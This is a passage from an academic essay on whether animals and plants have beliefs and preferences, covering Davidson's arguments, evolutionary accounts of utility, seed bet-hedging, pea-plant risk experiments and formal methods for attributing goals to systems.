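Even if beliefs had contents as fine-grained as those of sentences, it would not follow that believers must speak. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* that this inference is valid only if nothing but language can have such contents. Jerry Fodor thought that creatures think in an inner language that they need not be able to speak. The philosopher Peter Carruthers adds that Einstein had some thoughts that most of us could not state.

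### How large must the network be?

One way to avoid the problem of the oldest tree is to say only that the dog believes, *of* that oak, that the cat went up it. The philosopher David Armstrong thought that we ordinarily mean this, and leave open how the dog thinks of oaks. Davidson replied that the dog must still pick out the tree somehow, and that it cannot think of anything as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. He thought that there is no fixed list of these beliefs, but that wherever we start, we soon reach some that seem necessary and that we have no idea how to look for in a dog.

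Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their background beliefs, so a strict version of this view would imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson required no fixed list of background beliefs, so he could answer that a botanist and a child both have beliefs about oaks, although they know different things about them. But then the dog may also have beliefs about trees, with different background beliefs. It may take trees to be solid, stationary things that smell of other dogs and that cats can climb but dogs can't. Davidson's examples come from what people know about trees, and he gave no reason why a dog's background beliefs should be the same.

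Hurley's *Making sense of animals* argues that an animal can act for reasons without what she calls conceptual abilities, which would let it take any piece of information apart, recombine the pieces and use them in any context. An animal that acts for a reason can combine the same goal with different means, and the same information with different goals. It can also make mistakes, and try something else when one method fails. By contrast, an animal that salivates where food usually arrives will keep salivating even if an experimenter withholds the food whenever it does, so it isn't salivating in order to get food. Hurley thinks an animal can meet the conditions for acting for a reason in some contexts and not in others, and so occupy "islands of practical rationality".

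In decision theory, the same probability has to guide several choices. If the dog's probability that the cat is in the oak is 0.8, that number should affect whether it barks, waits, circles the trunk or leaves to eat. A jay might use its probability that the feeder is full in every decision about food but in none about hawks. Savage's theorem could not yield probabilities for such a bird's whole life, but it might yield them for the small world of feeders.

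Carruthers argues that even ants and bees have beliefs and desires. On his realist account, an animal must have some states that carry information and others that set goals. These states must be distinct from one another, interact in ways that depend on their contents, and together select what the animal does. They must also have an internal structure that affects what they cause.

Much insect behaviour fails this standard, as he acknowledges. The *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks the burrow again. Experimenters can make her repeat this indefinitely.

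Carruthers finds better evidence in navigation. A Tunisian desert ant tracks its position relative to its nest by dead reckoning. At each turn, it combines the distance it has covered with its direction of travel, which it gets from the polarization of sunlight. Carruthers thinks simple conditioning cannot explain this. Dead reckoning alone would not satisfy Hurley, though, because an ant could do it and still use the information for only one purpose, getting home. The case for beliefs is stronger in an animal that can use a map of its surroundings to pursue several goals.

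Bees can also carry a rule from one sense to another. In an experiment by Giurfa and colleagues, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bees learned to choose the corridor matching the colour of the entry room, then matched smells without further training. This is more than a fixed response to a stimulus, though it falls well short of knowing that trees burn. Starzak and Newen reject Carruthers's view that a state either is a belief or isn't. They treat states as more or less belief-like, depending on how independent they are of other states. On their view, a bee's state could be closer to a belief than the salivating animal's, but less close than a person's.

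### The missing coin

Davidson argues from an example that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. He believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. He could stop believing that the coin is there without being surprised. To be surprised, he thinks, he must also notice that what he now believes differs from what he believed before, and this is a belief about a belief. He then claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to such surprises.

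Roskies replies that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that the argument fails on each meaning. Psychologists often test for a demanding version of the concept by asking whether a child understands that someone else can have a false belief. On the usual account, children pass at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so they have beliefs before they have this concept. Some researchers think infants pass nonverbal versions of the test. If those researchers are right, the concept does not require language.

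An undemanding version requires only that a creature grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Here Roskies cites an experiment that the psychologist Karen Wynn published in 1992. Five-month-old infants saw one toy and then another go behind a screen. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Researchers using the same method have found that monkeys, too, look longer at what they did not expect.

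Davidson could answer that these infants are only startled, which he distinguished from being surprised. Their longer looking shows that an expectation failed, but not that they have any thoughts about that expectation. This is a fair reply to the experiment, but he still needs a reason why having beliefs requires the capacity for reflective surprise, and he mostly just asserts that it does.

Decision theory does not support Davidson's argument. If the dog sees the cat in the maple, its probability for the oak drops from 0.8 to 0, and it runs to the maple. The theory describes this using only probabilities about where the cat is. "I used to think it was in the oak, and I was wrong" would be a further event, to be added to the decision table only if some choice depended on it. Malcolm made the same distinction when he held that a dog can be aware of something without being aware that it is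 aware of it.

Roskies also considers a version between these two, on which a believer must be able to attribute mental states to others. Brian Hare and colleagues found that subordinate chimpanzees approach food near a dominant male only when he can't see it. This suggests that they keep track of what he sees, which is less than attributing beliefs to him. Roskies accepts that attributing beliefs may require language, but finds no argument in Davidson that a believer must be able to attribute them. She suspects that his argument seems convincing because readers take the concept of belief in the undemanding sense when he says that believers need it, and in the demanding sense when he says that it requires language.

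### Learning that one was wrong, without words

Davidson links the concept of belief to language by arguing that two people who talk to each other must think about the same things, even to disagree. Each therefore has the idea of a shared world that may not be as either of them believes. This makes it plausible that talking is enough to give someone the idea of objective truth, but the argument also requires that nothing else could give someone that idea.

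The philosopher Donald Weiss had offered a counterexample. Arthur is a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone and without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. He has learned that fire softens metal. One day he heats a new metal, hammers it and finds it as hard as before. He tries again, paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs and reflects on them. Since Davidson holds that beliefs require language, he has to say that Arthur is not surprised, but nothing in Arthur's behaviour supports that.

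There are more ordinary ways to discover that the world is independent of oneself than the fictional Arthur's. Hurley's example is the control of movement. When I turn my head to the right, I expect a stationary object to swing left across my view. If it stays in the middle, I see it as moving. An animal that keeps track of such effects can distinguish changes it makes from changes in the world, and its efforts to change the world often fail. Roskies adds that joint action might serve the same purpose as conversation, and that I must already take you to be part of an external world before talking to you can teach me that there is one.

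### Dogs and missiles

Dennett would say that a dog has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. Davidson replied that someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. They would be justified but wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who built the missile. Fellows (2000), in *Animal Belief*, likewise argues that even if we can best explain animals' behaviour by treating them as believers, it doesn't follow that they literally have beliefs.

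That is a good objection to anyone who infers the realist claim from successful prediction alone, but it gives no reason to think the claim is false. Nobody designed dogs to chase cats, as people design missiles to chase targets. Davidson himself noted that many animals behave far more like us than missiles do, and that we often have no better explanation of what they do.

The strongest part of Davidson's case is the problem of content, which concerns how to describe an animal's beliefs. Davidson conceded that the need for a network of beliefs suggests only that there can't be *much* thought without language. A dog may well be unable to believe that the cat is in the oldest tree, or that it will be there next Tuesday, but it can still have a belief about where the cat is now, which the words "in the oak" roughly describe. Someone could insist on reserving "belief" for creatures that can think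 about truth and error. In *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich (1979) thought the dispute was over whether our concept of belief properly applies to animals, not over what animals are like. A decision theorist should therefore include in the dog's decision table only distinctions that could affect what the dog does. The table can still use "oak" as a convenient label, provided nobody infers from it that the dog has beliefs about acorns.

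## Would evolution give an organism probabilities and utilities?

If a jay's brain contains states that function as beliefs and desires, natural selection produced them. The nervous tissue they require uses energy, and comparing options takes time, during which a hawk may arrive. Selection would favour such states only where they improve the animal's behaviour enough to outweigh these disadvantages.

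The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1996 that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with complexity in its environment, meaning differences in the world that matter to the agent. In a simple environment, a fixed response is enough. For example, a moth can steer by light with a fixed response as long as there are no artificial lights, such as candles, nearby.

### From a puff of air to a belief-like state

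In 2003, another philosopher, Kim Sterelny, worked out how this pressure might produce something like belief. Spurrett summarizes Sterelny's account in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*. It starts with the cockroach, which runs when hair cells on its head respond to a gust of air. Predators cause enough of these gusts that running is worthwhile. Sterelny calls this a detection system, in which a single cue triggers a single behaviour.

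A reed warbler has a harder problem, because a cuckoo's egg can look very much like its own. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, suggests that the warbler might do better than judging by appearance if it were readier to reject an egg when it has not yet laid any that season, or when it has recently seen a cuckoo nearby. Sterelny's term for keeping track of one fact with several cues is "robust tracking", and his term for having several possible responses to the same fact is "response breadth". An animal with both may have a *decoupled representation*, a lasting state that several cues can change and several actions can draw on. A warbler with such a state for "there is a cuckoo nearby" could use it in deciding whether to reject an egg, guard the nest or abandon it.

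This state might still be all-or-nothing, whereas a subjective probability comes in degrees. Degrees could be useful when different actions become worthwhile at different probabilities. Suppose rejecting a suspicious egg is worthwhile whenever the probability of a cuckoo is above 0.2, but abandoning the nest is worthwhile only above 0.7. A warbler whose cuckoo state is either on or off will do both or neither, while one with a graded state can reject the egg at 0.5 and keep the nest.

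### A common scale for food, water and safety

Keeping track of cuckoos helps a bird only if something also ranks its possible actions. Spurrett's efficiency argument is that preferences rank actions well. He defines a preference as an inner state that attaches a value to an available action, given the situation and the animal's needs. This state need not be conscious or take part in deliberation.

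The argument starts from the claim that choosing actions efficiently is difficult. Actions use energy, water and time, expose the animal to predators, and bring returns as different as food, rest and mates. They also require the same body, so a dog can't walk and scratch itself at once. An animal could solve this problem by giving each action a value that changes with the animal's needs, so that drinking ranks higher as the animal dries out. Spurrett concludes that selection will favour preferences when their benefits outweigh their drawbacks and they can evolve from what the animal already has.

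To compare a drink with a meal, the animal needs a *common currency*, a single scale on which it can value both. Calories can't be that scale, because the animal is sometimes short of water or time instead. Spurrett therefore thinks the scale must be more abstract than any of the goods it compares, and he calls it utility.

In 1996, the neuroscientists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover concluded that orderly choice must involve a single scale. Their rats chose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain, sometimes with both combined in one option, and adjusted their choices to what they were giving up. Spurrett claims only that such a scale is one good way to produce orderly choice.

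He also cites evidence that some brains have one. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher trained monkeys to choose between targets by looking at them, and rewarded them with juice. Before each eye movement, the activity of neurons that help control such movements varied with how much juice the monkey could expect from the target. Klein, Deaner and Platt later found that neurons of this kind reflected the value of social rewards as well as drinks. These findings support a realist claim about utility, but only for one kind of choice, and a correlation doesn't show that the neural activity causes the choice.

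An animal could have preferences of this sort without having beliefs. Spurrett's model is a method from computer science called model-free reinforcement learning. The learner stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it after each reward:

new value = old value + a × (reward − old value),

where a is a small fraction. Suppose a jay starts with a value of 4 for flying to the garden, finds a peanut worth 10, and has a = 0.1. The new value is 4.6. An empty feeder would have lowered it to 3.6. If the feeder is full on four mornings in ten, the value will hover around 4, which is the expected utility of going there. But the jay has stored neither the 0.4 nor the 10, only the result of multiplying them.

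Work on dopamine suggests that some brains learn in roughly this way. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Spurrett argues that recognizing a situation while it is present is not enough for belief, because the animal can't use that recognition for anything once the cue has gone. On this view, a jay can recognize the garden without believing that it is looking at the garden.

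### Could fixed rules do the job?

Some animals manage without comparing values. A giant sea slug eats almost any animal matter it meets, including other slugs and their eggs. It spares its own eggs because a hormone it releases while laying them stops its mouth from moving, not because it ranks them below other food. The roboticist Rodney Brooks designed machines on a similar principle, in which one layer of control overrides another. Sterelny, too, thinks that most animals need only a fixed order of drives, since the signals from an animal's own body are usually reliable.

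Spurrett disputes this last point. Artificial sweeteners set off receptors for sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much salt is already in the body, so an animal can't determine its needs directly from these signals. A fixed order also wastes opportunities. A jay that always put water before food would fly past a large meal to get a sip. Real animals make finer trade-offs. Very hungry ones, for example, will feed in places that better-fed ones avoid as too dangerous. Even if an animal switches between broad modes such as feeding and fleeing, it still has to choose within each mode. Herring gulls, for instance, prefer to brood some eggs over others, depending on the eggs' size, shape and colour.

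These replies work against a rigid order of drives, but less well against rules in general. "If very hungry, ignore distant hawks" is a rule, and enough rules like it could reproduce any trade-off. But the animal might need a great many of them, since five needs, each at one of three levels, can combine in 243 ways. An animal with a common scale could instead work out five values and add them up, provided the needs don't interact much. The case for preferences is therefore good for a jay, which has many needs and many ways to meet them, and poor for a slug that is laying eggs.

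Efficiency alone would lead us to expect organisms that represent expected utilities comprehensively and consistently. Spurrett says that none of them do, and gives several reasons:

- Nerve cells register amounts relative to a shifting baseline. The value an animal gives an option can therefore depend on what else is on offer.
- Animals may simplify a choice by making it in stages, settling on feeding over resting before they compare places to feed.
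- Some responses are so urgent that they bypass comparison altogether.
- A brain probably evaluates options in several places, and the results can conflict.

He expects real preferences to be detailed in some areas and coarse in others. An animal might rank its foods in fine detail but switch from feeding to fleeing whenever danger passes some threshold.

### Seeds that spread their bets

Selection can also make behaviour fit a probability even when no individual has a state that represents it. In the standard example, *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) models an annual plant whose seeds either sprout or lie dormant in the soil.

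In a simple version of his model, a share g of the seeds sprouts each year. With probability p the year is good, and each sprout yields Y new seeds before it dies. In a bad year all the sprouts die without seeding. Dormant seeds always survive. The number of seeds is therefore multiplied by 1 − g + gY in a good year and by 1 − g in a bad one. The table takes p = 0.6 and Y = 10 and follows one seed's descendants through ten years, of which six are good:

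| Share that sprouts | Good year | Bad year | Average of the yearly factors | Descendants after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 2.8 | × 0.8 | 2.0 | 197 |
| 0.56 | × 6 | × 0.44 | 3.8 | 1,820 |
| 0.9 | × 9.1 | × 0.1 | 5.5 | 57 |
| 1 | × 10 | × 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

A plant whose seeds all sprout has the best average year but, as Rees (1994) points out, dies out in the first year that reproduction fails. Growth multiplies from year to year, so what counts in the long run is the average of the *logarithms* of the yearly factors:

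p·log(1 − g + gY) + (1 − p)·log(1 − g).

To find the best share, we set the derivative with respect to g to zero:

p(Y − 1)/(1 − g + gY) = (1 − p)/(1 − g), which gives g = (pY − 1)/(Y − 1).

For p = 0.6 and Y = 10, the best share is 5/9, or about 0.56. If pY is less than 1, it is zero. Law and Xue (2023), in *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment*, generalize the formula to dormant seeds that survive each year with probability V by replacing both 1s with V. When each sprout yields a great many seeds, the best share is close to p.

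John Kelly had found the same principle for gamblers in 1956. Someone who bets repeatedly on a favourable game should stake only part of their money each time, because losing everything on one bet would leave them nothing to bet with. Biologists call the plant's version bet-hedging. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) reports that a smaller share of seeds sprout in desert annuals whose reproductive success varies more from year to year, which fits the model.

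The formula is still an idealization. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) objects that it maximizes growth over an infinite future, while real populations live through a finite one. Ten bad years in a row would leave even the best lineage in the table with about three of every ten thousand seeds, which would wipe out a small population. Cohen also assumed that the plants already had a store of dormant seeds. *How seed banks evolve in plants* (2026) notes that his analysis therefore leaves out competition between plants with such a store and plants without one.

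### Whose probability is it?

A botanist who counted sprouts and seeds could solve the formula for p. If 5/9 of the seeds sprout and each sprout yields ten seeds in a good year, then p = (g(Y − 1) + 1)/Y = 0.6. This resembles how Ramsey's procedure yields a jay's probability that the feeder is full, but it is hard to say who has the probability of 0.6.

The seed itself does not maximize expected utility. A seed that gave a good year a probability of 0.6 and maximized its expected number of offspring would always sprout, since sprouting yields 6 on average and staying dormant preserves just one seed. Changing the seed's utilities doesn't help. If it sprouts with probability 5/9, its expected utility is 5/9 of the expected utility of sprouting plus 4/9 of that of staying dormant. This can never be higher than the better of the two, so an expected utility maximizer would never strictly prefer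 to randomize.

The lineage is a better candidate. It grows as if it gave good years a probability of 0.6 and had a utility equal to the logarithm of its number of seeds. *Playing it safe* (2023) similarly shows that a bacterial population grows fastest when its "probabilistic model" matches the environment. But this is only an as-if claim, because no lineage compares 0.2 with 0.56. Lineages with different shares exist side by side, and after ten years one has nine times as many seeds as another.

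The lineage also doesn't change its "belief" when the evidence changes. Suppose good years now occur only three times in ten. The best share falls to 2/9, at which the lineage would grow by about 17% a year. With its old share of 5/9, it shrinks by about 3% a year and keeps shrinking unless a mutant with a lower share takes over. Friedman's leaves likewise stay where they grew when somebody shades the tree. A realist should say that nobody has this probability. The 0.6 is a fact about the weather, and past selection has adjusted the plants to it.

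Even the as-if probability depends on what kind of risk the plants face. In the example, all the sprouts live or die together. Suppose instead that each sprout has an independent 0.6 chance of surviving to yield ten seeds, perhaps because ants eat the rest. A large lineage then gets close to six seeds per sprout every year and does best if every seed sprouts. A botanist who mistook one kind of risk for the other would infer the wrong probability. Brennan and Lo (2011) make the general point that selection can favour behaviour that is worse for the individual but better for the population when individuals share a risk, though not when their risks are independent.

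Whom we treat as the chooser can also affect whether evolution leads to expected utility theory. Cooper (2009), in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, offers a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice strategies, which no rival strategy can displace, conform to Savage's axioms. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, argues that evolution under risk can instead favour choices that violate expected utility theory. In the seed example, the theory fits the lineage but not the seed.

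Seeds can do slightly more than sprout at random with a fixed probability. Law and Xue simulated a plant whose bad years came in runs of about five, and let a seed's chance of sprouting depend on its age. Age carried information about the coming year because seeds that sprout during a bad run leave no descendants. Populations that used age grew faster than those in which a fixed share of seeds sprouted each year, and the advantage rose with the number of years a seed could track, up to about the length of a bad run. Age is therefore a state of the individual seed that helps predict the weather. But it is a single cue used for a single decision, so it is closer to the cockroach's hair cells than to a decoupled representation.

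### Eight for certain, or four or twelve

An animal that is short of food may survive only if it gambles. Suppose a small bird must eat ten items by dusk to survive the night. One patch will certainly provide eight items, and another will provide either four or twelve, with equal chances. Both patches average eight, but the bird will die if it chooses the first and has an even chance of surviving if it chooses the second. If it needed only six items, it would be sure to survive at the first patch and would still have only an even chance at the second.

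Behavioural ecologists call this the energy-budget rule. An animal should seek variable rewards when the average is less than it needs and avoid them when the average is enough. The bird can maximize expected utility in both cases if utility depends on survival rather than the number of items. If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 whether the bird needs ten items or six, while the certain eight items have a utility of 0 if it needs ten and 1 if it needs six.

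A bird that follows the rule reveals very little about its beliefs. When it needs ten items, gambling is better if the probability of getting twelve is above zero. A bird that assigned this a probability of 0.05 would make the same choice as one that assigned it 0.9. So would a bird that had no probabilities and went to the more variable patch whenever it was hungry.

### Peas in two pots

In 2016, Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested the rule on pea plants, which have no nervous system. They grew each plant with its roots split between two pots. Experimenters can do this by cutting the tip off a seedling's first root so that two equal roots develop, as *The Effects of Nutrient Dynamics on Root Patch Choice* describes for an earlier study of peas. Each plant grows in two soils at once, and its "choice" is how much root it grows in each.

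In a preliminary experiment, the plants grew more roots in the pot with more nutrients. The researchers then gave both pots the same average concentration, but kept it constant in one and varied it in the other. They weighed the roots after three months (Taylor, *Evidence of Risk Assessment in Plants Reported*). When the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot, and at 0.15 grams per litre or higher, they grew more in the constant pot (Oxford University, *Not so pea-brained after all! Pea plants demonstrate ability to ‘gamble’*, 2016). *Beyond average*, a conference abstract on an experiment of the same design, reports that plants in poor condition grew 25% more root mass in the variable pot, and plants in good condition grew 58% more in the constant one.

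The ecologist Bernhard Schmid (2016), in *Decision-Making*, called this a rational decision of a kind rarely observed in animals. The decision is rational in Kacelnik's biological sense if the plants grew where growth best served their fitness. It is only weak evidence of economic rationality, since a preference between two pots can't be intransitive.

Kacelnik did not conclude that plants are intelligent, and said that nobody yet knew how they respond to variance or whether their physiology is specifically adapted to risk. He told The Wire that nutrients affect both the individual root and the whole plant, and that these effects must combine to produce the response. Shemesh guessed that plants have "an arsenal of simple rules".

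A simple rule would be enough to produce the reversal. Suppose a root grows by 0, 1, 4, 7 or 8 millimetres a week at nutrient strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that extra nutrients help most in the middle of the range. It grows 1 millimetre a week at a constant strength of 1, but averages 2 if the strength alternates between 0 and 2. At a constant strength of 3 it grows 7, but it averages only 6 if the strength alternates between 2 and 4. This root would "gamble" in poor soil and "play safe" in rich soil without detecting either variability or the plant's needs.

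Adding a third pot could help distinguish this explanation from the energy-budget rule. A plant would have its roots divided among one poor constant pot, one poor variable pot and one very rich pot. If each root responds only to its own soil, the plant should still grow more roots in the variable pot than in the constant one. If the plant's overall condition controls the response, the rich pot should reverse that preference.

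## Is the attribution empty, since any behaviour fits some utility function?

The pea plants' root growth fits both a rule about survival and a simple growth curve. It also perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to growing exactly as the plant grew and 0 to growing in any other way. We can construct such a function for any system that follows a fixed rule by assigning, for each sequence of inputs, 1 to the output the system would produce and 0 to every other output. A stone, a thermostat and a jay then all maximize utility, whatever they do, so we seem to learn nothing about a worm from hearing that it maximizes utility.

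The axioms of expected utility theory alone don't rule out this recipe. If a jay chooses a peanut over a seed, a seed over a berry, and a berry over a peanut, no utilities for the three foods fit this circle of choices. But we could count "a peanut instead of a seed" and "a peanut instead of a berry" as different outcomes, and likewise for the other foods. The three choices then involve six outcomes, and we can assign a utility of 1 to the three the jay took and 0 to the three it left. Joyce's rule for describing outcomes allows this if the jay cares about what it gave up, and an observer who insists that it does can always explain circular choices this way.

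### A world in which only this behaviour succeeds

McGregor and colleagues turned the objection into a theorem. They describe a system by its *policy*, the full rule for how its outputs depend on its inputs so far. A policy covers what the system would do in every possible situation, so it contains far more than any record of what a jay has done.

They attribute beliefs and a goal together, as a single *teleo-environment*. This is an imagined world that receives the system's actions and sends back sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal of "success" or "no success" that the system can't see. A policy is optimal for this world if no other policy is more likely to produce at least one success. This is equivalent to maximising expected utility, where a history has utility 1 if it contains a success and 0 otherwise. The imagined world doesn't have to resemble the real one, since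 it represents what the system supposedly believes.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that every deterministic policy is the *only* optimal policy for some teleo-environment, by constructing that environment. For a thermostat, the environment shows a random temperature at each step and produces a success with probability 3/4, as long as every action so far was the one the thermostat would have taken. After a single wrong action, no further success is possible. The thermostat never takes a wrong action, so its probability of having had no success after n steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. A rival policy that always gets its third action wrong has only three chances of success, so it fails with probability 1/64. Any other rival also has some probability of failing, so the thermostat's policy is the only optimal one.

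A policy that randomizes can't be uniquely optimal in this way, because at least one of the deterministic policies it mixes does as well. For the same reason, a seed maximizing expected utility would never strictly prefer to randomize.

The result changes if the system has limited memory. Suppose a driver wants to leave a motorway at the second exit, but all the exits look alike and the driver can't remember passing any. No fixed choice works, since always turning means leaving at the first exit and never turning means staying on the motorway. A driver who turns with probability p at each exit leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only optimal strategy for a driver without memory, but an observer who overlooked the memory limit would mistake it for noise.

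### Beliefs that assume failure

Even a made-up attribution can meet the requirement that beliefs change with the evidence. McGregor and colleagues show that if a system has no limits on memory or computation, the beliefs attributed to it can always change in an orderly way. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after each action and sensor reading, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to take account of the action and the reading. Unusually, it also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has.

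For example, suppose the first step has a 0.9 chance of succeeding and leading to place X, and a 0.1 chance of failing and leading to place Y. The system can't tell X from Y. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring the first. Only one success is needed, so B is the better choice because it makes at least one success certain, whereas A leaves the probability at 0.9.

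An observer who updated only on the sensor readings would give X a probability of 0.9. McGregor and colleagues' update rules X out, because reaching X would have meant success, and so gives Y a probability of 1. They also show how to keep ordinary Bayesian updating, by attributing to the system a model of the world in which no second success is possible. Under that model Y has a probability of 0.1, and B is still the best action because the system's actions in X no longer matter. Both attributions fit the same behaviour, but the first makes the system certain that it is in Y and the second makes it fairly confident that it isn't. Savage's theorem, by contrast, fixes the probabilities and leaves only the zero and unit of utility open.

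### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some attribution always fits, but not that all fitting attributions are equally good. McGregor and colleagues grant that their framework can't rank the attributions that fit. They doubt that it would ever be useful to explain a real agent's behaviour by saying it believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does.

Such a belief can't predict anything the thermostat does, because we can write it down only if we already know the thermostat's complete policy. By contrast, we can test the claim that a jay gives a full feeder a probability of 0.4, and values a peanut at 10, a seed at 4 and nothing at 0. If the claim is right, the jay should take a food worth 5 over a trip to the garden, and we can watch to see whether it does.

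Finding out whether a system has *any* utility function worth attributing is harder when nobody has proposed one in advance, because we then need a way to exclude functions that merely copy the behaviour.

### Limiting what the system may care about

The simplest way to give the attribution content is to restrict what utility may depend on. If it can depend only on which food the jay eats, no utility function fits the circular choices. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use a similar restriction in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They measure how strongly a system pursues goals over a chosen set of variables, which can leave out the system's own actions. If the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score. They therefore see little point in asking how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

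It is surprisingly hard to restrict utility enough to rule out any behaviour. Suppose a walker crosses an open floor marked out in squares. If utility can depend on the sequence of squares visited, it can favour any walk, because the squares determine the moves. Making utility depend only on the final square doesn't help, since every walk ends on some square and that square could be the target. To rule out walking in circles, we need a further assumption, such as that the walker prefers to reach its target sooner and stay there.

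Each restriction is also a claim about what matters to the system, and that claim may be wrong. For example, a bird may visit a poorer feeder to gather information rather than food. The restriction therefore needs independent support, such as evidence of what the animal can perceive or what it has worked for in other experiments.

### Holding one attribution fixed as the system learns

McGregor and colleagues consider only outward behaviour. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer also knows a machine's internal states and how they change. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent collects rewards by acting on a world whose state it can't see directly. The observer interprets each internal state of the machine as a probability distribution over the hidden states of such a world, and this interpretation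 has to meet two conditions:

- When an input arrives, the machine must move to an internal state whose probabilities are the ones that Bayes' rule gives.
- The machine's output must be the best action, given those probabilities and the attributed rewards.

The condition on updating comes from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021). Biehl and Virgo added the condition on action.

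Their example is a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as its probability that the hidden state is 1 and not 2. The machine produces output 1 if the number is below 0.1188, and output 2 otherwise. Suppose the number is 0.5, so that the machine produces output 2. In the attributed world, the next hidden state then has a 0.45 chance of being 1, and input 2 arrives with probability 0.1 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2. If input 2 does arrive, Bayes' rule gives

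(0.45 × 0.1) / (0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.6) = 0.12,

and the machine's stored number does change to 0.12. Another input of 2 takes it to about 0.105, and the machine switches to output 1. An observer who has interpreted the first number as a probability is not free to interpret the later ones in some other way.

The conditions don't require the beliefs attributed to the machine to be true. If they are false, the machine is reasoning correctly from a mistaken view of its surroundings.

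But the trivial recipe still meets both conditions, at least for a deterministic machine. Let the hidden state be an exact copy of the machine's internal state, changing in the same way with each input. Let the reward be 1 for the output the machine gives in that state and 0 for any other. The machine is then always certain and right about the hidden state, and always takes the best action. Consistency is therefore a real test only if the observer first specifies the hidden states, for instance "feeder full" and "feeder empty".

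The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats the internal states of a physical system as representing probability distributions over the outside world, and as changing roughly as Bayesian inference requires. According to McGregor and colleagues, its proponents have applied it to non-living systems since their earliest papers. One objection is that this makes the principle too permissive. If many non-living things also have these belief-like states, then finding them in a worm doesn't show that the worm has anything like a jay's belief about a feeder.

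In one respect the principle is stricter than the theorem about teleo-environments, because work based on it usually looks for a single privileged set of beliefs, tied to the environment the system actually or typically inhabits. But Biehl and Virgo point out that in the original version, the attributed model comes from the actual environment and so can't differ from it. That makes the original version a poor account of subjective probabilities, because an agent's probabilities can be wrong. The charge that the attribution is empty has less force against a specific model that uses the principle to predict what a particular animal will do, because the model's predictions can fail.

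### Which description is shorter?

Another approach compares the attribution with a description that mentions no goals. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a "device" when they describe directly how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" when they describe the utility function that it maximizes. They start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability and use Bayes' rule to update on the system's behaviour. Within each kind, they propose giving shorter descriptions more weight, with each additional bit halving it. (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.)

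Suppose a walker in a maze makes twenty moves, each in one of four directions. Each move takes 2 bits to specify, so listing them all takes 40 bits. The walker may instead be taking the shortest route to one of sixteen target squares. Naming the target takes 4 bits, but we must add the fixed length of a planner, a program that finds shortest routes. Assume that each target has only one shortest route and that the planner takes 10 bits, which is unrealistically few but keeps the numbers small.

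| Description of the walk | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| List of the twenty moves | 40 |
| Shortest route to one of sixteen targets | 4 + 10 = 14 |
| Top utility for making exactly these twenty moves | 40 + 10 = 50 |
| "Always go right" (if the walk is straight) | 2 |

The target description is 26 bits shorter than the list of moves, so it starts with about 67 million times the weight. The trivial utility function starts with less weight than the list, because its description must include every move plus a planner that has nothing to compute. The clearest answer to the objection is that a trivial utility function fits every walk but always makes the description longer.

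If the walk is straight, "always go right" is even shorter, and the goal explains nothing extra. We would have to start the walker somewhere else to find out whether it has a goal. If it then turns left to reach the same square, "always go right" is false, but the target description covers the new walk with no additional bits.

The advantage of the target description is smaller when more routes fit the goal equally well. On an open floor, there are 184,756 equally short routes to a square ten steps across and ten steps up. Specifying which one the walker took requires about 17.5 more bits, for a total of 31.5.

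Orseau and colleagues tested their method in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move based on the previous move and the kind of cell ahead, while the agents headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table below scores each kind of description by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed moves, so lower is better.

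| Walk | Device score | Agent score | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
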